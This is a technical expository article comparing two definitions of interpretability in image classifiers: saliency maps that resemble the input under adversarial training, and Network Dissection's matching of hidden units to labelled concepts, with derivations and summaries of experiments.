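# Two definitions of interpretability in vision models: attribution maps that resemble the input, and hidden units that encode concepts

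## What the two definitions say and where they came from

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "table lamp". Since the early 2010s most classifiers have been deep neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that an automatic procedure sets. Researchers call a network "interpretable" when they think they can find out why it gives the label it gives. In research on vision models the word has at least two meanings. Some researchers call a network interpretable when an image-sized map, computed for one picture, shows the outlines of the things in that picture. Others call it interpretable when parts inside the network respond to things that people have names for, such as dogs, wheels, stripes or the colour red. The two usages developed separately, and they lead to different conclusions about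 a well-known training method.

### Classifiers, layers and units

A neural network is a chain of fairly simple functions, called layers, each of which works on the output of earlier ones. In the notation of *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020), the last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score or logit. A further formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the scores favour the wrong label. ImageNet, the usual dataset for this work, has about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

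Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. A *unit* is one neuron or, in a convolutional network, one channel of a layer, and its grid for a given image is called its activation map. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and fairly small network, has 256 units. These units are called "hidden" because they sit between the pixels and the scores.

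### Attribution maps and feature visualisation

An attribution map scores how much each pixel matters to a model's output. The plainest kind is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced with a linear example. Suppose that the score of class $c$ for an image $I$, written as a long list of pixel values, were simply

$$S_c(I) = w_c^{\top} I + b_c .$$

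Then the size of each entry of $w_c$ would tell how strongly the matching pixel moves the score. A deep network is nowhere near linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0},$$

the list of rates at which the score changes as each pixel changes. Laid out in the shape of the image, the gradient is the saliency map. Simonyan and his co-authors dropped the signs and, in colour pictures, kept the largest value among a pixel's three colour channels; other researchers keep the signs, or take the gradient of the loss instead of the class score. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it.

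The linear example also shows a weakness that Fong and Vedaldi (2017) pointed out in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The gradient of a linear classifier is $w_c$ for every image, so its saliency map contains no information about the image. In a deep network the gradient varies between images, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Fong and Vedaldi think this may be why saliency maps tend to be diffuse, with high values in places where nothing relevant is visible.

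Researchers have developed several other kinds of attribution map to get better results. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that weights each activation map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heat map (14 by 14 cells for the network VGG). Masking methods change the image and measure how the class score changes. Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest region whose deletion, usually by blurring, makes the score drop sharply. *RISE* (2018) describes a method that applies many random masks to the image and averages the masks, weighting each by the class score of the image under that mask.

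Feature visualisation holds the network's weights fixed and optimises an image, step by step, until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did this for class scores, searching for the image that maximises $S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$, where the second term keeps the pixel values from growing without limit. Earlier work had done the same for hidden units. Selvaraju and colleagues distinguish these synthetic images, which describe a model overall, from attribution maps, which describe individual predictions.

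### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, yet enough to change the network's label. For virtually any image that a standard network classifies correctly, such an alteration exists. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote as a single objective:

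$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution the images come from. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted alterations $\delta$, for instance all those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted alteration that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low on the altered images. In practice, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a small step along it (or along its signs), brings the alteration back into $\mathcal{S}$ if the step has left it, and repeats. The network then trains on the altered image.

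So the attack uses the input gradient, which is also what a saliency map displays. Training against the attack consists of making steps along that gradient less harmful, so it would be odd if the gradient looked the same afterward.

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared a standard ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was more accurate on attacked images (36.11% versus 0.35%) but less accurate on ordinary images (57.90% versus 76.13%).

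### A claim about a map and a claim about a vocabulary

The definition that rests on attribution maps, the map definition for short, appears most openly in Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. They call the saliency maps of robust classifiers more interpretable on the ground that "structures in the input image also emerge in the corresponding saliency map". They also put a number on the resemblance, the input-gradient alignment

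$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla \Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert \nabla \Psi(x)\rVert},$$

where $\Psi$ is the score of the predicted class. For images of equal norm, the number is larger the more nearly the gradient, as a pattern of pixel values, is proportional to the image or to its negative. Etmann and colleagues warn against treating alignment and interpretability as the same thing. In a picture of a handwritten digit the background pixels are zero, so the gradient there drops out of the inner product, even if the network's score depends on a stroke being absent from that spot.

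The unit definition comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which defines interpretability "in terms of alignment with a set of human-interpretable concepts". The procedure names a unit after the labelled concept whose image regions best overlap the unit's strong activations, provided that the overlap passes a threshold. It then scores a layer by the number of different concepts matched by at least one of its units. Etmann and colleagues also use the word "alignment", but for a relation between a gradient and an image rather than between a unit and a concept.

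The map definition applies to one network's prediction about one image and one class. To judge the whole network, a researcher has to average over images. The unit definition applies to the concepts encoded in the network, independent of any particular prediction. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on attribution methods, uses the common terms "local" for explanations of single decisions and "global" for explanations of the model as a whole. Measuring the resemblance between gradient and image requires no human labels beyond those used in training. But Network Dissection needs a large collection of images with concepts marked in them, and a unit gets no credit for matching a concept missing from that collection, even an ordinary one.

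One experiment shows that neither property implies the other. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's 256 fifth-layer units, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. But if the next layer first undoes the rotation, the network's outputs are the same as before for every image. The gradients of those outputs with respect to the pixels are therefore also the same, and so are the saliency maps. A network can thus lose most of its interpretability under the unit definition while its score under the map definition stays the same.

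### Two separate histories

The unit definition appeared in print first. By 2017 several groups had found hidden units that seemed to represent recognisable things, including a unit for table lamps in a network trained only to classify places. Bau and colleagues asked whether these units were a real feature of what networks learn or "a chimera", and built a procedure to count them automatically across many networks.

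The map definition began as a side remark in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), which mainly argues that robustness and ordinary accuracy can conflict. A later section on "unexpected benefits" shows loss gradients for handwritten digits, small photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of robust models follow edges and other features that people notice, while those of standard models look like noise. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training makes the network ignore tiny pixel changes, as people do, and so brings it closer to human vision.

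The evidence was a set of pictures judged by eye, and Tsipras and colleagues called their experiments "only exploratory". They described the gradients as "human-aligned". They credited Andrew Ross and Finale Doshi-Velez with an earlier version of the finding, from networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient, and that paper's title already included the word "interpretability". Etmann and colleagues then set out to explain the finding, using the word "interpretable". A year later, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that it was still unconfirmed whether robust networks are easier for people to understand, though they noted that much research already relied on the idea.

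### The puzzle

Researchers have studied adversarial training under both definitions, and the results point in opposite directions. It makes saliency maps clearer, but when Chen and colleagues ran Network Dissection on ImageNet networks of three architectures, they found that the robust models had fewer units for objects and parts than the standard ones, and more for colours and textures. These were not the networks that Tsipras and colleagues had examined, though they were trained by the same method. Still, adversarial training appears to make a dog's outline clearer in the saliency map while leaving the network with fewer units that respond to dogs. Both measurements may be correct. A unit for red is as easy to name as a unit for dogs, so whether the change is a loss depends on whether one counts every nameable unit or only those for objects. Chen and colleagues also see no conflict. They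 found smoother filters and simpler units in the robust models, and they think the smoother gradients fit the same shift towards simple functions.

### Three questions in one word

Part of the trouble is that "interpretable" can mean that an explanation looks sensible, that it is true of the model, or that it lets a person predict what the model will do. The same explanation can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

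Looking sensible is the easiest standard for a map to meet and the weakest evidence. A program that traced the edges in a photograph without using the network would produce a very sensible-looking map. Nielsen and colleagues note that researchers generally judge attribution maps by looking at them, that this may be unreliable, and that nobody has a correct explanation to compare them with.

Truth to the model is usually called fidelity or faithfulness. The tutorial defines a faithful map as one that gives high scores to the features whose removal most damages the network's performance. Fong and Vedaldi give a more general definition, in which an explanation is a rule that predicts the model's response to certain inputs, and its faithfulness is measured by how often the rule is wrong. When they let the optimiser choose deletion masks freely, one mask put fine swirls along the rim of a cup,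 and the network no longer recognised the picture. The mask was faithful, since the altered image did defeat the network, but it was useless for explaining why the network had recognised a cup. They then forced the masks to be smooth. The noisy saliency map of a standard model is a milder case of the same problem, since it is an exact derivative but a viewer can learn very little from it.

An explanation can also be true and still lead a person to the wrong prediction. Nielsen and colleagues give a one-line network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$, whose output stays at 1 for every input above 1. At $x = 3$ the gradient is correctly zero, because small changes to the input don't change the output. Someone who took the zero to mean that the input does not matter would expect the output to stay at 1 if the input were set to 0, but it drops to 0. Fong and Vedaldi's rules do make predictions, which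 brings them close to the third question, but a formula makes those predictions. Only an experiment with people can settle whether a person could make them using the explanation.

Input-gradient alignment alone measures only how the attribution map looks. Network Dissection goes further by checking each unit's name against marked regions of real images, so the name is at least roughly true of the unit's strongest responses. The name can still mislead. In Chen and colleagues' study, an AlexNet unit labelled "spiralled" also responds strongly to car wheels and clocks. A good match between a unit and a concept also does not show that the network's output depends on that unit.

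## Theory: why robust models have gradients that look like the image

Tsipras and colleagues could only guess why the gradients of robust models follow the outlines in a picture. Etmann and colleagues derived an explanation. They began with a classifier simple enough to work out by hand, for which robustness and input-gradient alignment are equal, and then examined what makes the two differ as the classifier becomes more like a real network.

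### A linear classifier

The derivation needs a definition of robustness at a single image. For a classifier $F$ it is

$$\rho(x) = \inf\{\lVert e\rVert : F(x+e)\neq F(x)\},$$

the length of the smallest change $e$ that alters the label. Geometrically, this is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface in pixel space where the label switches. The correct label plays no part in the definition, so a classifier can be robust and wrong.

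Suppose there are two classes and the label is the sign of $\Psi(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$, where $z$ is a fixed list of weights. A change $e$ adds $\langle e, z\rangle$ to the score, and the label flips once this addition outweighs the score. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points along $z$ or directly against it moves the score furthest, by $\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert$. The smallest change that suffices therefore has length $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\lVert z\rVert$. Since $z$ is also the gradient of the score,

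$$\rho(x) = \frac{|\langle x, z\rangle|}{\lVert z\rVert} = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\lVert\nabla\Psi(x)\rVert} = \alpha(x).$$

The distance to the boundary and the alignment both equal $\lVert x\rVert\,|\cos\delta|$, where $\delta$ is the angle between the image and the gradient. Neither can therefore exceed the length of the image, and both equal that length when the gradient is a multiple of the image.

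We can check this with a two-pixel image, $x = (3,4)$, which has length 5. With weights $(1,0)$, the score is 3, the boundary is the line where the first pixel is zero, and the distance and the alignment are both 3. With weights $(3,4)$, the score is 25 and the weights have length 5, so the distance and the alignment are both 5. This second classifier has a saliency map identical to the image, and no classifier of this form is more robust at this image.

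A bias term breaks the equality between alignment and distance to the boundary. If the score is $\langle x,z\rangle + b$, the bias moves the boundary but doesn't change the gradient. With a bias of −2, the first classifier's score at $(3,4)$ and its distance to the boundary both fall to 1. With a bias of +2, both rise to 5. The alignment is 3 in either case. Raising the bias further can make this classifier arbitrarily robust at this image without changing its saliency map, but the classifier will then give nearly every image the same label.

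Etmann and colleagues offer two fixes. The first is the inequality $\rho(x) \le \alpha(x) + |b|/\lVert z\rVert$, which is too loose to be useful for the bias of −2, where it bounds a distance of 1 by 5. The second measures the alignment at a shifted image, $\xi = x + b\,z/\lVert z\rVert^2$. Here $\xi = (1,4)$, where the alignment is 1, equal to the distance.

### Many classes and many layers

With more than two classes, the label changes when some rival's score overtakes the score of the predicted class $i^*$. What matters is the gap between the two. If the gap shrinks at a constant rate as one moves away from $x$, the distance to the point where it closes is the gap divided by the length of its gradient. Taking the nearest rival gives what Etmann and colleagues call the linearised robustness:

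$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j\neq i^*}\frac{\Psi^{i^*}(x)-\Psi^{j}(x)}{\lVert\nabla\Psi^{i^*}(x)-\nabla\Psi^{j}(x)\rVert}.$$

Most image classifiers use ReLU activations, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides pixel space into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function plus a constant. The formula is exact if the region around $x$ extends to the decision boundary. It usually doesn't extend that far, but Etmann and colleagues found that the distances given by the formula still correlated closely with those found by a strong attack.

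Let $\Psi^\dagger$ be the gap between the scores of the predicted class and its nearest rival, and let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of that gap. Replacing the ordinary saliency map with $g^\dagger$ in the definition of alignment gives the *binarised alignment*, $\alpha^\dagger(x) = |\langle x, g^\dagger\rangle|/\lVert g^\dagger\rVert$. Roughly, if the predicted class is dog and its nearest rival is wolf, the ordinary map shows how each pixel affects the dog score, while $g^\dagger$ shows how each pixel affects the dog score's lead over the wolf score.

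The binarised alignment equals the linearised robustness whenever $\Psi^\dagger(x) = \langle x, g^\dagger\rangle$. By Euler's homogeneous function theorem, this holds for every function that satisfies $\Psi(ax)=a\Psi(x)$ for all $a>0$. Most feedforward ReLU networks without biases satisfy this condition, because multiplying by weights and setting negative values to zero both satisfy it. Depth alone therefore doesn't break the equality.

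Real networks do have biases. For these, Etmann and colleagues show that each class score splits in two:

$$\Psi^i(x) = \langle x, \nabla_x\Psi^i(x)\rangle + \beta^i(x), \qquad \beta^i(x) = \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial\Psi^i(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

The first part behaves like a bias-free network. The second collects the effect of all the biases $b_k$ and stays constant within each linear region. Subtracting the rival's score and dividing by the length of the gradient gives an upper bound, and a further step brings back the ordinary saliency map $g$ of the predicted class:

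$$\tilde\rho(x) \;\le\; \alpha^\dagger(x) + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert} \;\le\; \alpha(x) + \lVert x\rVert\,\lVert\bar g^\dagger-\bar g\rVert + \frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}.$$

Here $\beta^\dagger$ is the difference between the two classes' bias parts, and a bar marks a gradient scaled to length 1. The middle term on the right grows with the angle between the map for the class and the map for the gap.

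These inequalities only bound robustness from above. If robustness keeps rising, some term on the right-hand side must rise too, but it need not be the alignment. In the two-pixel example with a bias of +2, the bias term accounted for all of the extra robustness. Which term grows in a trained network has to be measured.

### What the experiments found

Etmann and colleagues trained their models with double backpropagation instead of adversarial training. This method adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$ on the input gradient of the loss, and it also makes networks harder to attack. They varied $\lambda$ to produce a graded series of models. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with $\lambda$ between 10 and 180,000, and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\lambda$ between $10^4$ and $10^7$. They then estimated the distance to the boundary with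 three attacks, using 1,000 adversarial examples per model, and computed the linearised robustness.

On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness for every estimate of robustness used. On MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off.

The results for individual images are less favourable to the theory. On MNIST, images with higher linearised robustness also had higher alignment. On ImageNet there was no visible correlation in any of the models, so a photograph far from the decision boundary was no more likely to have an aligned saliency map than one close to it. Etmann and colleagues explain why the median alignment can still be higher in more robust models. On ImageNet the inner product of the image and the normalised gradient is negative about as often as it is positive, so the median alignment measures how widely these products scatter around zero, and they scatter more widely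 in the more robust models. The derivation was about single images, but for photographs the evidence only supports a link across a population of images.

Measuring the terms of the bound helps to explain the difference between the datasets. As the ImageNet models became more robust, the binarised alignment's share of the first bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, and the linear part's share of the score gap grew from about 40% to nearly 100%. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty pushes these networks towards the linear case, so that their robustness rises and becomes more closely linked to alignment at the same time. On MNIST, the linear part made up almost the whole gap until the median linearised robustness reached about 2.4, then dropped quickly to less than half. The alignment stopped rising at around the same point.

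Later measurements fit the conjecture for photographs. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced the network's normalised curvature more than a thousandfold compared with ordinary training. Low curvature means that the gradient changes little near the image, but the equality also requires the bias part to be small, which low curvature does not guarantee.

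### Changing the map without changing a prediction

A different objection concerns what the gradient of a class score can show at all. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, depends only on differences between scores. With two classes and scores $f_1$ and $f_2$,

$$p_1 = \frac{e^{f_1}}{e^{f_1}+e^{f_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_1-f_2)}}.$$

Adding any function $h(x)$ to both class scores leaves their difference unchanged for every image, so the probabilities, the loss and the accuracy don't change either. But the gradient of the first score becomes $\nabla f_1 + \nabla h$, and $h$ can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) conclude in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the gradient of a single class score is meaningless on its own.

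In the two-pixel example, adding the same function to both scores changes the alignment without changing the classifier's decisions. Let $f_1 = x_1$ and $f_2 = 0$. At $(3,4)$ the predicted class is the first, the boundary is 3 away and the alignment is 3. Adding $h = 2x_1+4x_2$ to both scores turns the first into $3x_1+4x_2$, whose saliency map is identical to the image, and the alignment rises to 5. Adding $h = 3x_1-3x_2$ to the original scores instead turns the first into $4x_1-3x_2$, whose gradient is perpendicular to the image, and the alignment falls to 0. In all three versions the gap between the scores is $x_1$, with gradient $(1,0)$, so the boundary is 3 away and the binarised alignment is 3.

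So the ordinary alignment can move between its lowest and highest possible values while the classifier's behaviour stays fixed. $h$ can't change the gradient of a score difference, because it cancels. Etmann and colleagues' bounds still hold, since the term for the angle between the two maps changes to compensate, but in their main experiments they plot the ordinary alignment against robustness, and $h$ can alter that alignment. They note that score differences carry information about the decision, while score values need not.

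The weakness also affects Grad-CAM heat maps. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), a small alteration to a network changed the map meant to locate a soccer ball when it was computed from the class score, but not when it was computed from the probabilities. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) describes a remedy that uses the class score minus either the mean of the other scores or a smooth version of their maximum. The contrastive maps in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) likewise explain why the model favours one class over a specific alternative.

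For two classes, the gradient of the loss on an image of the first class is $-p_2(\nabla f_1-\nabla f_2)$. This is a multiple of the gradient of the gap, so $h$ cancels here too. Tsipras and colleagues started the discussion with pictures of loss gradients, so the objection does not apply to those pictures. Srinivas and Fleuret raise a milder objection to loss gradients. Adding a tiny, very high-frequency ripple to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient a great deal. Also, where the network is confident in the first class, $p_2$ is close to zero, so the loss gradient almost vanishes and noise can obscure it.

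*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) claims that the gradients of robust classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack used in adversarial training depends on them. For the gradients of class scores, this can't be right as stated. The attack works on the loss, which depends on the scores only through the softmax, at the altered image as well as the original. Adding the same function $h$ of the image to every score therefore leaves the adversarial loss unchanged too, even though it can change the score gradients. So the training objective does not strictly require the structure found in the score gradients of robust models.

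### The classifier as a model of images

If the shared part of the scores is free to be anything, it is odd that saliency maps have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret's answer begins with a rearrangement of the softmax formula:

$$f_i(x) = \log p(y=i\mid x) + \log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}.$$

The first term is the prediction. The second is the same for all classes, and one can read it as the logarithm of a probability density over images, up to a constant. On this reading, the classifier also estimates how typical an image is. A saliency map made from a class score combines the gradients of both terms. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that the map looks structured when this implicit density resembles the real distribution of images.

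Srinivas and Fleuret tested this with four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally. The second had a penalty, called score matching, that pulls the implicit density towards the data, and the third had a penalty that pushes it away. The fourth had a penalty on the size of the input gradient. They then changed random inputs step by step to raise a class score and had a separately trained classifier label the results. It recognised the intended class in 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% with score matching, 16% with the reverse penalty and 80% with the gradient penalty. The saliency maps followed the same broad pattern. They were clear for the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty and noisiest for the one with the reverse penalty. Accuracy did not follow this pattern, and was highest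 for the ordinary network (78%) and lowest for the score-matched one (72%).

Another of their tests poses more of a problem for reading saliency maps as explanations. They took the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important, replaced them with the image's mean value, and gave the images to the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better than the ordinary network's own map at identifying pixels it could do without. A map that explains another network better than that network's own gradient does presumably reflects a good deal about photographs in general. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using score gradients for interpretation, but recommend one of these two kinds of model to anyone who must use them.

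The connection to adversarial training is suggestive but unproved. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that adversarial training has effects similar to those of score matching. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) points out that its procedure resembles the training of energy-based models, a family of generative models. Both use gradients to search for an input that strongly activates some output, then adjust the weights to weaken that input's effect.

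### Directions that lead away from natural images

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) explains the clear maps by the geometry of the data. Very few of the possible ways to fill a grid of pixels look like a photograph. Researchers usually assume that natural images lie on a *manifold*, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Some small changes to a photograph keep it on this surface, such as a dog turning its head slightly, while others move it off the surface, such as adding random speckle.

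Let $\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f$ be the part of the gradient that points off the surface. Srinivas and colleagues say that the gradient is aligned with the manifold if

$$\frac{\lVert\nabla^{\mathrm{off}} f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}$$

is small, and that the model is relatively robust off the manifold if off-manifold noise causes only a small share of the output change that noise in all directions causes. They prove that for very small random noise the two conditions coincide. The proof is short. A small change $u$ alters the output by about $\langle\nabla f, u\rangle$, so the average squared alteration is proportional to the squared length of whichever part of the gradient the noise can reach, and the share due to off-manifold noise is the fraction above. The theorem thus translates a statement about pictures into one about noise. It doesn't yet say that any network satisfies either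 condition.

The paper's explanation starts with the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distribution of images in each class. Each image is divided into a *signal*, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a *distractor*, the pixels that carry none, such as the lawn behind a cat if dogs appear on lawns just as often. The ideal classifier's output doesn't depend on the distractor, so its gradient is zero there and lies along what the paper calls the signal manifold. The explanation also relies on two hypotheses, that people see a gradient as meaningful exactly when it lies on this manifold and that robust networks come close to the ideal classifier in this respect.

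The second hypothesis needs defending because the usual robustness penalties treat all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues respond that training combines the penalty with the classification loss, which affects the directions differently. By Pythagoras, a penalty on the squared length of the gradient splits into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the training images apart, so shrinking the on-manifold part reduces accuracy. Sensitivity off the manifold doesn't help the network fit the data, so the off-manifold part can shrink without reducing accuracy. For a linear model with a penalty on the weights, this is a known theorem, since the weights end up as a combination of the training images. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for deep networks.

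They measured sensitivity to noise along and off the manifold in 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the models with several methods, including a gradient penalty, random noise and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the directions along the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. With little or no regularisation, the models were *more* sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As regularisation increased, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy fell steeply with it.

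Srinivas and colleagues compared the classifiers' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that estimates $\nabla\log p(x\mid y)$, the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class. The similarity rose with robustness up to a middle level and then declined. The decline also appeared on a reduced version of ImageNet when they made the robustness training strong enough. The linear theory doesn't predict this decline. The clearest maps came from models that were still accurate rather than the most robust ones. The researchers also added the letter "A" to handwritten digits as a distractor. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

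The sensitivity curves are stronger evidence than the comparison with the diffusion model. Srinivas and colleagues call the diffusion model a stand-in, since nobody has the gradients of the ideal classifier. But by Bayes' rule, $\log p(x\mid y)$ includes the general typicality of the image as well as the evidence for the class, and Srinivas and Fleuret found that typicality is irrelevant to the prediction. A gradient can therefore score well by looking like a photograph, even if it doesn't single out the signal. The similarity measure also uses the activations of another network, an AlexNet, instead of human judges. Finally, some datasets have many varied classes, so the background also gives clues to the label. There is then no distractor to separate from the signal, and even the ideal gradient would highlight everything.

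The assumption that off-manifold directions are useless may fail too. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) considers cases in which two classes overlap along the main directions of the data and only the remaining, off-manifold directions can separate them. The optimal classifier then has to use those directions. A standard network may also really be sharply sensitive to its input. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, which makes their plain gradients noisy, and that methods like Grad-CAM produce smoother but less faithful maps.

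Privacy research has since adopted the off-manifold account. A model inversion attack reconstructs a recognisable face from a face classifier by following its gradients. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows examples in which the gradients of adversarially trained models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

### Why the size limit on the attack matters

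Etmann and colleagues used Euclidean distance and left open whether another choice would change the results. Much adversarial training instead uses an $\ell_\infty$ bound, which lets each pixel change by at most $\varepsilon$. The best attack on a linear score then changes every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction and shifts the score by $\varepsilon\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The distance to the boundary becomes $|\langle x,z\rangle|/\lVert z\rVert_1$. For the image $(3,4)$, the weights $(3,4)$ now give a distance of $25/7$, or about 3.6, while the weights $(0,1)$ give 4. Under this bound, the most robust linear classifier uses only the brightest pixel, so its saliency map is no longer a copy of the image.

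Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove something similar for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They study a close relative of adversarial training, together with the usual penalty on large weights. The number of training images and hidden neurons grows without limit while the attack size and the weight penalty shrink to zero at matched rates. In the limit, training selects one of the classifiers with the lowest possible expected loss, namely one that minimises

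$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,d\mu(x) + c\cdot(\text{complexity of } f),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the images and $c$ a positive constant. Penalties on a sum of absolute values tend to push many entries to exactly zero. The saliency maps should therefore be *sparse*, with most pixels near zero and a few that stand out.

Lunk and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, both far outside the theorem's assumptions. Stronger adversarial training gave gradients with a smaller sum of absolute values and more entries below a fixed threshold. Hoyer sparsity also rose, and because it doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size, shrinking the whole gradient can't explain the increase. Hoyer sparsity did not rise when they limited the attack by its Euclidean length, or when they only strengthened the weight penalty. This is the best evidence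 that the $\ell_\infty$ bound itself produces the sparsity.

The theorem does not cover the original form of adversarial training, networks with many layers, or attacks of a fixed size. It also does not establish whether the few remaining pixels trace the outline of a dog. Lunk and colleagues discuss sparse and perceptually aligned maps together, but a sparser map can be less aligned. In the two-pixel example, the sparsest map has an alignment of 4 and the copy of the image has 5. Two models that both count as robust can have differently shaped gradients because their training limited the attack in different ways.

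### What alignment measures and what it leaves out

The decomposition of ReLU networks gives alignment an exact meaning as a ratio. The numerator is the size of the part of the class score that does not come from the biases, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which the score can change near the image. Alignment is useful for studying robustness, but it is a less direct guide to whether a map helps anyone. Etmann and colleagues' warning against conflating alignment with interpretability applies beyond handwritten digits on blank backgrounds.

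Alignment depends on how the pixels are encoded. In the earlier two-pixel classifier with score $x_1$, suppose we subtract 3 from the first pixel, much as standard preprocessing subtracts an average brightness. The image $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$, and the same score is now written $x_1+3$. The labels, the gradient and the distance to the boundary stay the same, but the alignment drops from 3 to 0. Alignments from two studies are therefore comparable only if both prepared their images in the same way.

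A gradient also scores higher on alignment if it copies the whole image, including parts that don't affect the label. Suppose the first of the two pixels shows a dog, the second shows the grass behind it, and the label depends only on the dog. On Srinivas and colleagues' account, the ideal gradient is $(1,0)$, which leaves out the grass and has an alignment of 3. A gradient that reproduces both the dog and the grass has an alignment of 5. Etmann and colleagues reasonably expect interpretability to improve when alignment rises "in discriminative regions", but their formula sums over all the pixels. Someone would have to mark where the dog is before the formula could be restricted to it.

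## How concepts in hidden units are measured

Unlike input-gradient alignment, Network Dissection starts with images in which people have marked where concepts, such as dogs, appear. A program can then check whether a unit's strong activations fall on dogs, and repeat the check for every other unit and every other marked concept.

### The procedure

Bau and colleagues combined five existing datasets into one, called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories:

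| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The rows add up to more than 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. Most concepts are labelled pixel by pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program gives every pixel one of eleven colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

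The program runs the network on all the images and records each unit's activation map. For each unit $k$, it finds the level $T_k$ that the unit's activation $a_k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images, so that $P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$. Each unit needs its own level because some units produce much larger activations than others. An activation map is far coarser than the image, so the program enlarges it to the size of the image by interpolation. The pixels where the enlarged map is at least $T_k$ are the unit's active region in image $x$, written $M_k(x)$.

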